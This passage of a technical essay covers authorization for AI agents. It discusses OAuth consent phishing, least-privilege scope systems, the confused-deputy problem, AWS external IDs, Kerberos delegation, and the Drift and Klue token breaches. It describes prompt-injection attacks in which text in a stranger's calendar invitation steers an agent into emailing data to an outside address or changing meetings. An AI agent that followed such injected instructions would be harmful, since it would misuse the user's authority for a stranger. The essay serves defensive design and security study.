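In 2025, criminals used a similar method against companies that keep customer records at Salesforce, as Google's threat intelligence team described that June. A caller posing as IT support talked an employee through connecting an app to the company's Salesforce account. The app was a modified version of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for importing and exporting records in bulk, and the criminals controlled it. Salesforce treated the employee's approval as valid, and the criminals exported the company's data. If the company had required an administrator to approve new apps, the employee could not have approved the app alone.

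In this attack, known as consent phishing, the attacker doesn't need a password or have to bypass any OAuth check, because the user creates a real grant. Narrower scopes would limit what an attacker could access through such a grant, but Data Loader is meant to move large amounts of data, so even an accurate description of its permissions would have looked normal.

Another difficulty is that agents may ask for approval many times a day. Some systems request it for every tool call and others only for risky ones, while ChatGPT and Claude's connectors ask once, when the user connects an account. NIST compares frequent requests to attacks that flood a victim's phone with login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent that keeps asking can train its user to click "allow" without reading. Bucci and colleagues describe how a cautious user can start with few permissions,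 approve each addition with less thought than the last, and finally grant many at once to stop the interruptions.

Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show that users were careless. To measure approval fatigue, researchers would have to include requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

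### Narrower grants

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests addresses coarse scopes directly. The client sends a structured description of what it wants to do, where a scope would give only a label. For the calendar half of Alice's errand, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "calendar_event_change",
      "locations": ["https://calendar.example.com"],
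      "actions": ["move"],
      "identifier": "project-meeting-2026-12-10",
      "new_date": "2026-12-11"
    }
  ]
}
```

The authorization server can show Alice these details and attach them to the token, and the calendar server can refuse any other request. This narrows both the operations and the resources the token covers, and a short expiry would limit how long it works. But the format only provides a place to write the limits, so the calendar provider has to define the type `calendar_event_change`, explain it on the consent screen and check every field when a request arrives.

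A limit on an agent's permissions disappears if any part of the system drops the field that records it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail server checks the credential properly but cannot enforce a restriction it never received.

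Someone also has to work out which permissions a task needs, and asking the user to do it for every request would be tedious. MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, derives them from the agent's plan. The agent first submits the list of API calls it intends to make. The system then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that permits all of them, where a scope's cost is the number of methods it allows. With $x_s = 1$ if scope $s$ is chosen and $0$ if not, the problem is

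$$\text{minimise } \sum_s \text{cost}(s)\,x_s \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{s \text{ permits } c} x_s \ge 1 \text{ for every planned call } c$$

If the plan is to read an event and then edit it, a scope for editing events covers both calls, so the solver doesn't add a read-only scope. The user can approve the selected scopes once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it.

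Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models doing the same job, on synthetic requests for ten real services. The models' choices allowed between 1.03 and 2.19 times as many methods on average as the solver's, depending on the model and the complexity of the task. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which models both omitted permissions that a task needed and granted ones it didn't, so telling a model to be stricter would not solve the problem. The solver added at most about 7% to running time, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of the requests, depending on their habits.

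MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse of permissions the agent already has. If a malicious email leads the agent to try to delete messages, the agent needs a new permission, which the user can refuse. If the email instead leads it to send a reply to a different address, the existing permission covers the call and MiniScope allows it.

Other designs also try to restrict the arguments of a call. The system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses a model to derive limits from the user's objective before the agent has read anything, so text in an invitation can't influence them. It blocks every tool the objective doesn't plausibly require, but it can fix only the values the objective determines. For Alice, it could fix the new day as Friday. It would have to leave the attendees' addresses open because the agent looks them up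 later, and those addresses are what a malicious invitation would try to change.

*Beyond OAuth* goes further, with permissions that cover an operation together with its operands. On a benchmark of five suites, the design allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that this way of dividing up tasks can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more than the user intended. It also argues that evaluations should measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system stops.

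Just-in-time grants limit how long an agent holds a permission. The agent starts with few or no permissions, receives each one when it needs it and loses it soon afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues propose a version in which an agent can extend its authority within limits set by its owner, but each extension uses up part of a budget. Operations that change more deduct more from the budget, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent can see these deductions when it plans, and a permission lapses when its lease ends or the budget runs out.

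The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside, all in one session. If $\phi$ is the fraction of the combination that the session has already accumulated or is now requesting, the multiplier is

$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

With one of the three properties the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

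That rule would block Alice's errand, because her agent reads an invitation that a stranger may have written, sees her private calendar and sends email. The agent would have to send the email from a separate session that hadn't read the invitation, and in this design only the owner can start one. The proposal is untested, and Parkinson and colleagues call its effectiveness an open question. They also note that an agent, unlike an employee, doesn't fear an audit, so it has no natural reason to save its budget.

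### When the agent has yet to choose its path

All these remedies face the objection that nobody knows the least privilege for a task until the agent has decided how to do it. Bucci and colleagues point out that the least privilege also changes as the agent works. Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while an agent can come up with actions that no scope listed.

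Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores code in repositories. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A common type of token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository the user can reach. A token restricted to reading that one repository would be much safer. But the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. With a narrow token, the user has to keep approving extensions, which brings back approval fatigue.

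Users can still set firm limits on an agent when they can't predict the steps it will take. Alice doesn't know whether her agent will edit the meeting or delete it and create a new one, but she knows it has no reason to share her calendar or erase her mailbox. Ibrahim and Li suggest limiting which resources an agent may touch, since listing all its possible actions is hopeless. For example, a company could let an agent edit proposals but not budgets. This works less well when the dangerous action uses the same resource and permission as the useful one. Bucci and colleagues describe an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, which would also let it put the money into a risky investment.

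Zhou and Zhang question whether the path should come first at all. MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the plan it receives, but a different plan might need less. If the agent can get the attendees' addresses from the calendar event, a plan that searches Alice's mailbox for them is needlessly intrusive, even if every permission in it is strictly necessary to that plan. They propose that the agent look first for a plan that does the job well enough with the permissions it already has. In their notation, $\Pi_q(g)$ is the set of plans that achieve goal $g$ to quality $q$, $A(\pi)$ is what plan $\pi$ requires, and $G$ is what the user has granted:

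$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

The agent asks for more permissions, settles for a reduced result or seeks clarification only if it finds no such plan. Sometimes no single plan is best, because one exposes private files on the user's computer and another sends data to an outside company. The user or employer then has to decide which is worse.

Zhou and Zhang also suggest granting authority in stages. Alice's agent could begin with permission to read events for a few minutes. Once it had found the meeting and the attendees, it could request permission to move that event and write to those six people. Rich Authorization Requests can express this kind of request. One approval could cover all the calls in a stage, so Alice would see two prompts instead of one for every call.

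Staging answers most of the objection for an errand like Alice's, where finding out what to do requires much less authority than acting. It helps less when the agent has to search a whole mailbox or code base to do that, since reading alone may expose the most sensitive material. The second request also depends on what the agent has read, including anything a stranger put in the invitation. Alice's approval is therefore useful only if the screen shows the actual date and the six addresses.

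## Programs tricked into misusing their authority

A malicious invitation can misdirect Alice's agent even if she has granted only the permissions her errand needs. The agent has her authority to send mail, and the stranger who wrote the invitation supplies the address. Software had this problem long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from two sources and is led to use one source's authority for the wrong party.

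### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977. Hardy's employer at the time, Tymshare, sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could give it the name of a file for debugging output.

Tymshare's staff had made the compiler collect statistics on how customers used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. SYSX also contained a file called BILL, which held Tymshare's billing information.

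A customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and entered it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing data.

Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate. It should have used its licence when writing statistics and the customer's authority when writing debugging output. The programmers knew this, but the operating system gave them no way to express it. Both authorities were ambient, meaning that they applied automatically to every request the compiler made.

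The obvious repairs don't work. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that directory name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. Hardy points out that the code was correct until Tymshare added the licence. To foresee the problem, the staff would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

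Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but doesn't stop users from tricking it. If the compiler's licence had let it write only to STAT, the operating system would have blocked it from opening BILL, and the billing data would have survived. But the customer could have named STAT instead and destroyed the statistics, because the compiler needs permission to write there to do its job.

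Tymshare tried a system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler had asked to open BILL on the customer's authority, the operating system would have refused. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the call didn't cover other kinds of authority in the system. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

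Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it to write statistics. The customer would supply a separate capability for the file that receives debugging output. A customer without access to BILL could not name it as the output file, because naming a file would require a capability for it. Hardy's later company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. Hardy reports that capability systems usually turned out smaller than their rivals because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

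### The argument against access lists

Most systems instead store an access list with each resource, naming the principals that may use it. Tyler Close's *ACLs don't* argues that this model can't make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information it needs is lost as messages pass between them. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, explains how access lists separate naming a resource from having permission to use it. This argument applies to the compiler with its licence narrowed to STAT.

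1. A program requests a file by name. Anyone can write the name, whether or not the access list permits them to use the file.
2. When the customer gives the compiler the name STAT, no permission travels with it.
3. The compiler asks to open STAT, and the operating system looks for the compiler on the file's access list, where it finds it.
4. The compiler makes exactly the same request when it records statistics. If the decision $d$ depends only on the requester, the operation and the file, then $d(\text{compiler}, \text{write}, \text{STAT})$ has to be the same both times.
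5. The operating system therefore has to allow both requests or refuse both. If it allows both, the customer can destroy the statistics, and if it refuses both, the compiler can't record any.

Step 4 is the weak point, because a designer can add information to the request. Tymshare's hats did this by indicating whose authority the compiler's request should use. A compiler could also look up the customer's permissions before acting, but Alan Karp objects, in Miller's (2026) mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, that a deputy often may not have access to a requester's permissions. Under US health-privacy law, for example, having that information could itself be a violation. Other systems check every program in the chain of calls that led to a request. Close replied, in a message quoted by van Kesteren (2009), that a browser can identify only the site a script came from, so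 it can't distinguish several small programs running in one page.

So the argument is sound for plain access lists, and the additions can work if programmers apply them correctly in every deputy. Whether capabilities are better overall is more contested. In a 2009 debate among web-standards engineers, Maciej Stachowiak of Apple objected that the literature Miller (2009) had cited mostly defended capabilities against particular criticisms, which didn't settle how to design a security system. Miller, who knew of no papers responding to the capability camp's analysis of confused deputies, asked in reply what more the science needed. A critic in a mailing-list thread on *Capability Myths Demolished* complained that the paper "cherry-picks examples" that suit capabilities.

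Miller and colleagues make a more modest claim than some of their allies, conceding that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. They compare capabilities to keys. A program that tries every key on its ring until one opens the door can still be confused, even though it could have chosen the right key first.

### The browser as a deputy

A web browser works for its user, but it also carries out the instructions in every page it displays. If Alice is logged in to her bank and opens a page on another site, that page can make her browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser automatically attaches the bank's session cookie. The request belongs to a genuine session, so the bank can't tell that Alice never asked for the transfer. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* attributes it to the ambient authority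 of cookies and extends the analysis to clickjacking, in which a malicious page places an invisible button from another site where the user is about to click.

Banks and other sites usually prevent the forgery by putting an unguessable secret in their own forms and rejecting any request that lacks it. The malicious page doesn't know the secret, so it can't construct a valid request. Waterken points out that this replaces ambient authority with explicit authority, since the request must now contain something that permits it. Another defence is a header that identifies the site a request came from, but Miller thinks this only shifts the problem without solving it.

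### AWS's external ID

Cloud customers often give outside vendors access to their accounts, for example to monitor spending. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), the customer does this by creating a role, a set of permissions that another account can take on temporarily. The customer writes a trust policy naming the vendor's account as the one that may assume the role, then gives the vendor the role's identifier, called an ARN.

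AWS describes a vendor that has permission to assume a role in each of its customers' accounts. If one customer obtains or guesses the Amazon Resource Name (ARN) of another's role, they can enter it on the vendor's website as their own. The vendor's software then assumes that role and gives the first customer access to the other's account. The victim's trust policy can't prevent this by checking who is calling, because the caller is the vendor.

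The remedy is an external ID, a string that the vendor generates for each customer. According to AWS's documentation, the customer adds it to the trust policy as a condition, and the vendor includes it whenever it assumes the role for that customer:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "111122223333" },
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "customer-7f3a" }
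  }
}
```

If a different customer now submits this role's ARN, the vendor's software sends that customer's external ID, which doesn't match, and AWS refuses the request. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) describes the general aim as letting the vendor show the role's owner who it is acting for. In Hardy's terms, the vendor has one hat per customer, and its software picks the hat based on who is logged in.

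This works only if customers can't choose the ID. Otherwise, an attacker could enter a victim's ID along with the victim's ARN and get through. AWS therefore insists that the vendor generate the ID. It also advises vendors to try assuming each new role without the correct ID, and to reject the role if the attempt succeeds.

In 2020, the security-testing firm Praetorian examined 90 vendors for *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* and found that 37% had implemented the external ID incorrectly. Another 15% displayed it correctly on their websites but didn't validate it on their servers. In a typical case, the web page showed the ID as fixed, but the server accepted an altered one. As a second safeguard, some vendors refused to register an AWS account that another customer had already connected. Most of the vendors were cloud-security companies, so general ignorance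 of security can't explain the results.

Datadog (2024), which sells monitoring software, later found that only 2% of the roles customers had created for third parties failed to require an external ID. This measures something different from the earlier, much worse figure. A role that requires an ID can still be exposed if the vendor lets an attacker enter the same one.

Praetorian and AWS also disagree about whether the external ID should be secret. AWS doesn't treat it as a secret, and anyone with permission to view the role can see it. Praetorian tells vendors to guard it like a private key. AWS is right when the vendor is careful to implement the scheme correctly, because an attacker who knows the ID still can't make the vendor send it. But many vendors implemented the scheme incorrectly, so Praetorian's advice is a sensible second line of defence.

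### Proxies and forwarded tokens in MCP

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns of a similar problem in proxy servers, which connect many agent programs to an outside service such as a calendar provider. The proxy registers with the provider once and uses the same client identifier for every program it connects. When Alice first connects her agent, she approves the proxy on the provider's consent screen, which leaves a cookie in her browser so that the provider doesn't have to ask again.

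An attacker can exploit this by registering their own program with the proxy and getting Alice to follow a link that begins a new authorization. The provider recognises the proxy and the cookie and skips the consent screen. The proxy then gives the attacker's program a code it can use to gain access in Alice's name, although she had agreed only to let the proxy act for her agent. To prevent this, the guidance requires the proxy to get Alice's consent for each program before sending her to the provider.

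The protocol also bans token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it there. A server may accept only tokens issued for its own use and must obtain a separate token for any service it calls. Without this rule, someone who stole a calendar token could use it through the MCP server. The calendar provider might also be unable to tell which program a forwarded request came from.

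These rules make servers check whose token they are using and for whom. The rules can't stop prompt injection, because the agent's token is the right one and Alice consented to its use.

### Prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem

Alice's agent acts much like Hardy's compiler when it follows an instruction in an invitation to email the attendee list to an outside address. It uses Alice's authority on a target chosen by a stranger, which fits Karp's definition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

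The definition is a little too broad, though, because any useful assistant acts on targets that other people have chosen. Alice, for example, wants hers to write to whichever colleagues are on the invitation. This is a problem when the person who chose the target had no right to direct Alice's authority towards it.

The agent is also harder to repair than the compiler. The compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, and a programmer knew which authority each should use. Capabilities let the programmer specify that authority in the code. A language model doesn't handle Alice's request and the stranger's text in separate pieces of code, so a programmer has no line of code to attach the right capability to.

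### How far capabilities help

Capabilities still protect Alice in some cases. Suppose her agent has one capability for changing Thursday's meeting and another for emailing its six attendees. If the invitation contains an instruction to write to an outside address, the agent can't follow it, because it has no capability for that address. This protection disappears if the agent has a general capability to send mail and fills in the address as text, because the address and the permission to write to it are then separate again.

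Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved in 2016 that capabilities can't prevent every attack of this kind. They define what it means for a program to be safe. Let $H_a(r)$ be the final content of a protected resource $r$ if the attacker does $a$, and let $W(r)$ be everything the attacker could have written to $r$ without help. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every such $r$ and every $a$,

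$$H_{a'}(r) = H_a(r) \text{ for all } a' \quad \text{or} \quad H_a(r) \in W(r)$$

So either the attacker makes no difference to the resource, or they had no need of a deputy.

Capabilities meet this standard when the attacker has to give the deputy a reference to the target, but not when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences what it writes or which branch of the program it follows. Rajani and colleagues compare influencing what the deputy writes to an attack in which a web server passes harmful input to a database that only the server can reach. They found restrictions under which capabilities prevent all attacks, but these restrictions make their small programming language useless for almost any practical purpose.

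Their alternative is provenance tracking, in which the system labels each value with the principals that influenced it. Before writing to a protected resource, the system checks that nobody without permission influenced the value. A low-overhead version follows values as the program copies them. A full version also records who influenced the program's choices, and the researchers proved that it stops every attack in their language. The table applies their results to Alice's errand.

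| What the stranger's text determines | Example | Capabilities | Tracking of copied values | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target the agent has no capability for | Email to an outside address | Stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A value the agent writes | Meeting moved to Monday | Don't stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Which action or capability the agent chooses | Meeting cancelled instead of moved | Don't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it |

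The last row is the most important for AI agents, because the model's job is to choose among actions. A model that has read the invitation may misuse any capability it holds. Full tracking would prevent this, but the system would then have to block all the model's changes to Alice's calendar, because a stranger's text may have influenced everything the model produces after reading it.

Alice also doesn't want to exclude outside influence completely. If an attendee writes that Friday morning is impossible, the agent should choose the afternoon. Rajani and colleagues allow this through endorsement, in which a programmer marks part of a program as deliberately acting on somebody else's influence. In their version of the compiler story, a customer may affect the bill by submitting a longer program but may not write an arbitrary amount. For an agent, somebody has to decide which outside influences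 to endorse, and has to do so before the text containing them arrives.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, a design from 2025, avoids labelling everything as suspect by dividing the work between two models. One model receives Alice's request but not the invitation, and writes a small program: find the meeting, get the attendees, change the date, send the email. A second model, which can't call tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. As Zhou and Zhang explain, an interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which others, and checks policies before each tool call.

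If the invitation tells the assistant to email an outside address, the planning model never receives the instruction. The instruction may still cause the second model to return the outside address when asked for something else, but the interpreter records that this value came from the invitation's text, so a policy can block its use as a recipient. Unlike limits fixed in advance, this check also covers addresses that the agent looks up during the task.

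CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks that includes prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. That is a modest loss for protection that doesn't depend on a model recognising malicious text. The loss varies by task, however, because CaMeL is least suited to tasks that can't be planned in advance because the agent has to read something to know what to do, such as "do whatever my manager's email asks".

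Zhou and Zhang suggest handling such requests by having the user authorise some flexibility in advance. Alice could let the agent follow instructions from her manager's task list, but only within a fixed set of actions. The agent could then act on an instruction to rearrange a meeting but not on one to forward her mailbox. Alice would decide what her manager may direct the agent to do, which is the kind of information that Hardy's operating system lacked.

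Other designs apply similar tracking in different places. Fides labels data for confidentiality and trustworthiness throughout the agent's work, and relies on trusted code around each tool to assign the labels. SPIDES labels the elements of a web page and checks them before a browser agent clicks or types. A multi-agent version of CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, so that text one agent has read doesn't become an instruction to the next. LLMbda has machine-checked proofs about how changes in protected inputs can affect visible results, but the proofs hold only within its formal model.

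The labels are a weak point. SafeFlow uses a model to annotate risks, so a mistake by that model can cause the rules that rely on its annotations to give the wrong result. If a tool's description doesn't mention that the tool forwards data to another company, the system may allow a disclosure that its policy forbids. If the system asks Alice about each blocked action, it also brings back the approval fatigue that narrow permissions cause. Prudentia tries to reduce this by giving the planner the policies and data labels at the start, so the planner can look for a route that needs fewer approvals.

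Even an accurate label may not settle whether an action is allowed. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer cannot contain a malicious instruction, but a "yes" from someone without authority to approve would still cause confidential data to be sent outside the organisation. Alice's attendee list has the same weakness. If she organised the meeting, the addresses on the list are a reasonable guide to whom she wants to tell. If a stranger organised it, they may have added the outside address, and a policy that accepts any address from the attendee field will let the email through.

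## Intermediaries that hold many people's credentials

The company that operates Alice's agent stores a refresh token for each of its customers on its servers. If it has 10,000 customers, it can change 10,000 calendars, and so can an intruder who gains enough access to its systems. Alice can read every consent screen carefully and still lose her data, because the intruder never deals with her or her agent.

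When one service stores credentials for many users, a single compromise exposes them all. A service can also hold one credential that works for every user, as Exchange Online did with its actor tokens. Windows networks had both arrangements before OAuth existed.

### Kerberos delegation in Windows networks

Company networks that run on Windows commonly use Kerberos to log people in. When Alice logs in, a central server called the Key Distribution Center (KDC) gives her computer a ticket-granting ticket. When she opens a service, such as an internal website, her computer presents this ticket to the KDC and gets a service ticket that works only for that service. Each ticket comes with a secret session key, and whoever uses the ticket must prove that they know the key, so a thief who copies only the ticket can't use it.

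Suppose the website displays sales figures from a database. The web server could query the database under its own account, but that account would need access to everyone's figures, and the web server would have to decide which ones Alice may see. *Wagging the dog* (Shamir, 2019) notes that access control is more robust if the web server queries the database as the user, so that the database applies the user's permissions. But Alice's service ticket works only at the website, so Microsoft built ways for the web server to get further tickets in her name.

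This is impersonation by the test that Bucci and colleagues propose, though Microsoft calls it delegation. In the sample application in Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Kerberos Extensions*, the database reports the person at the browser as its caller and does not mention the web server in between.

The first design, from Windows 2000, is now known as unconstrained delegation. Alice's computer sends the web server a ticket-granting ticket in her name, together with its session key. Until the ticket expires, the server can use them to reach any service as Alice. This solves the original problem, because the database can apply her permissions. But the server keeps a reusable ticket for each person who connects, and an intruder on the server can steal them all. If a domain administrator, who controls the whole network, visits the website, the intruder can act as a domain administrator. Microsoft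 later described the design as too risky for companies to enable, because they had no way to exclude untrusted servers.

Windows Server 2003 introduced constrained delegation, in which the web server no longer needs Alice's ticket-granting ticket. It sends the KDC the service ticket she used at the website and requests one for the database in her name. The KDC refuses unless the database is on a list attached to the web server's account. An intruder on the server can then reach only the listed services.

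The same release added protocol transition, for people who log in to the website by some other method and so have no Kerberos ticket. The web server gives the KDC the user's name and gets a ticket for that user without a password or any other proof. Shamir calls this impersonating users "out of thin air". To limit the danger, Microsoft required a domain administrator to set a flag on a server's account before the server could use such tickets at other services. A server with the flag can act as almost any user with only its own key and no stored tickets, even if that user has never opened the website. The exceptions are accounts that an administrator has marked as too sensitive to delegate.

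A count of user-and-service pairs shows how much an intruder gains in each case. Let $C$ be the users whose tickets the server currently holds, $U$ all the users on the network, $S$ all the services and $L$ the services on the server's list:

$$\text{unconstrained} = |C| \times |S| \qquad \text{constrained} = |C| \times |L| \qquad \text{with protocol transition} = |U| \times |L|$$

Suppose an intermediary has 2,000 users, 300 of whom have connected today, and there are 50 services, two of which are on its list of permitted services. An intruder who controls the intermediary can reach 15,000 combinations of user and service without the list (300 × 50), 600 with the list (300 × 2), and 4,000 with the list and protocol transition (2,000 × 2). Protocol transition therefore undoes part of the reduction the list achieved, and the intruder no longer has to wait for an administrator to connect.

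Constrained delegation also had two weaknesses. It worked only within a single domain, a division of a Windows network. According to Microsoft's *Kerberos constrained delegation overview*, the people who ran a database also had no way to know which web servers could access it on users' behalf. Resource-based constrained delegation, introduced in Windows Server 2012, fixed both problems by moving the list to the database's own account. The list now names the servers that may act for users there, and the database's administrator controls it.

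Moving the list made the special flag unusable, because the flag belonged to the web server's account and the KDC now checks only the database's account. Microsoft explains that the KDC therefore always allows protocol transition in this design, as though the flag were set. To compensate, the ticket contains a marker that shows whether the user proved their identity or a service merely named them. The database's administrator can refuse users who were merely named, but has to write a rule to do so.

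Shamir's 2019 research showed that the new design also changed who could grant this power. Only highly privileged administrators could configure the older forms, but a computer could edit its own new list, as could anyone who controlled its entry in the network directory. Control of the entry therefore became a way to take over the machine. Shamir also found that combining the new design with the older constrained delegation let a server without the special flag impersonate users, so the 2012 feature weakened a protection from 2003. One resulting attack affected every domain-joined Windows 10 computer in its default configuration.

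| Design | Who sets the limit | What the web server needs | What an intruder on the web server can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Nobody, once an administrator trusts the server | A ticket-granting ticket from each user | Any service, as anyone who has connected |
| Constrained | Domain administrator | Users' service tickets, or its own key if it has the flag | Listed services, as anyone who has connected, or as almost anyone if it has the flag |
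| Resource-based | Whoever controls the target's directory entry | Its own key | Targets that list the server, as almost anyone |

Microsoft told Shamir that it would improve its documentation instead of releasing a security update. It even listed resource-based delegation among the features customers should use. Shamir advised companies to block the feature if they didn't need it and to mark all computer accounts as too sensitive to delegate.

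Letting the target's owner decide is a sound idea, but Microsoft attached the decision to an existing permission, the right to edit a directory entry, which people had received for other reasons. Tymshare made a similar mistake when it gave its compiler a licence that changed what the existing code could do.

### The Drift breach

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, bought it in 2024. Companies usually connected the chatbot to their customer records at Salesforce, and some connected it to email and other services. Each connection produced OAuth tokens, and Drift stored all its customers' tokens in its own AWS cloud environment.

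In 2025, an intruder stole the tokens. According to The Record, the intruder first broke into Salesloft's GitHub account and had access to it from March to June. The intruder copied material from the company's code repositories, added a guest user and spent months exploring the Salesloft and Drift systems before taking the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

Google's threat intelligence team reports in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. More than 700 organisations were possible victims. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that the tokens stood for sessions that users had already authenticated. The intruder never had to log in, so alarms for suspicious logins had nothing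 to detect. The customers' records attributed the queries to Drift's connection, and Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) adds that the queries often looked just like Drift's normal work.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Salesloft then believed that the campaign hadn't affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues at Google confirmed that this was wrong. The intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators now told customers to treat every token that Drift held as compromised. The first response had dealt with Salesforce, where the damage was visible, but the intruder had reached the store that all the tokens came from.

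OAuth did limit the damage in one respect: the email tokens opened only the accounts that people had connected to Drift, not their colleagues' mailboxes. A Windows server that can use protocol transition lacks this limit, because it can act for users who never consented.

Investigators assessed that the intruder mainly wanted to find more credentials. After exporting the records, the intruder searched them for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The stolen data included support cases, where people describe technical problems and sometimes paste in a password or key. So the customers' Salesforce accounts also stored many credentials, although nobody had designed them to do so.

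SpecterOps recommends drawing such connections as an attack graph. An ordinary list of permissions shows that a particular developer can read a code repository and that Drift can read a customer's sales records, and each entry may look reasonable by itself. An attack graph joins the entries into routes, in this case from a GitHub account to a chatbot's cloud environment, then to hundreds of companies' records, and then to any system whose password appeared in those records. SpecterOps argues that most companies never map these links. Even a Drift customer that tried could have mapped only the last part of the route, because the earlier part ran through Salesloft's systems.

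Other vendors had similar breaches in the following months. In November 2025, intruders used connections belonging to Gainsight, another vendor with apps for Salesforce. A breach at Context.ai, an AI company, followed in the spring of 2026. Trend Micro dates its start to around February, when malware on an employee's computer stole corporate credentials. About a month later, the intruder took customers' OAuth tokens from Context.ai's cloud environment and used one, which belonged to an employee of the web-hosting company Vercel, to get into that company.

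### Klue and the disused credential

Klue sells market intelligence, and its customers connect it to Salesforce and other tools so their sales staff can see information about competitors. On 11 June 2026, an intruder added code to the service that manages these connections. The code collected the access and refresh tokens customers had entrusted to Klue, and the intruder used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

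Published accounts differ in how they describe the credential that let the intruder in. Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026) reports that Klue's chief executive first called it a "legacy credential" associated with an integration service. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, calls it a service-account credential. The best evidence is Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), which reports the results of an outside investigation. It identifies the credential as a GitHub personal access token, a string that a developer creates so that a program can use the developer's GitHub account. The token had been compromised earlier, and the investigators couldn't establish how.

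The security company Huntress (2026), one of the victims, explains why the credential still worked. Klue had created it to prototype a connection to another company's product, and it remained active after Klue abandoned the prototype. Huntress doesn't identify the credential as the GitHub token, and Klue's summary doesn't mention the prototype. But the two descriptions fit together well and nothing suggests a second credential, so they very probably concern the same one.

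If so, the credential outlived its purpose because closing a project doesn't cancel the tokens people made for it, and an unused token causes no errors that would remind anyone to delete it. Microsoft observes that companies often create apps for a temporary purpose and rarely remove them, while the apps keep their permissions. Removing unused credentials by hand is hard because there are so many. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, such as service accounts and keys, in which they outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1. Klue has since blocked personal access tokens throughout its GitHub organisation and switched to alternatives, including credentials that expire automatically.

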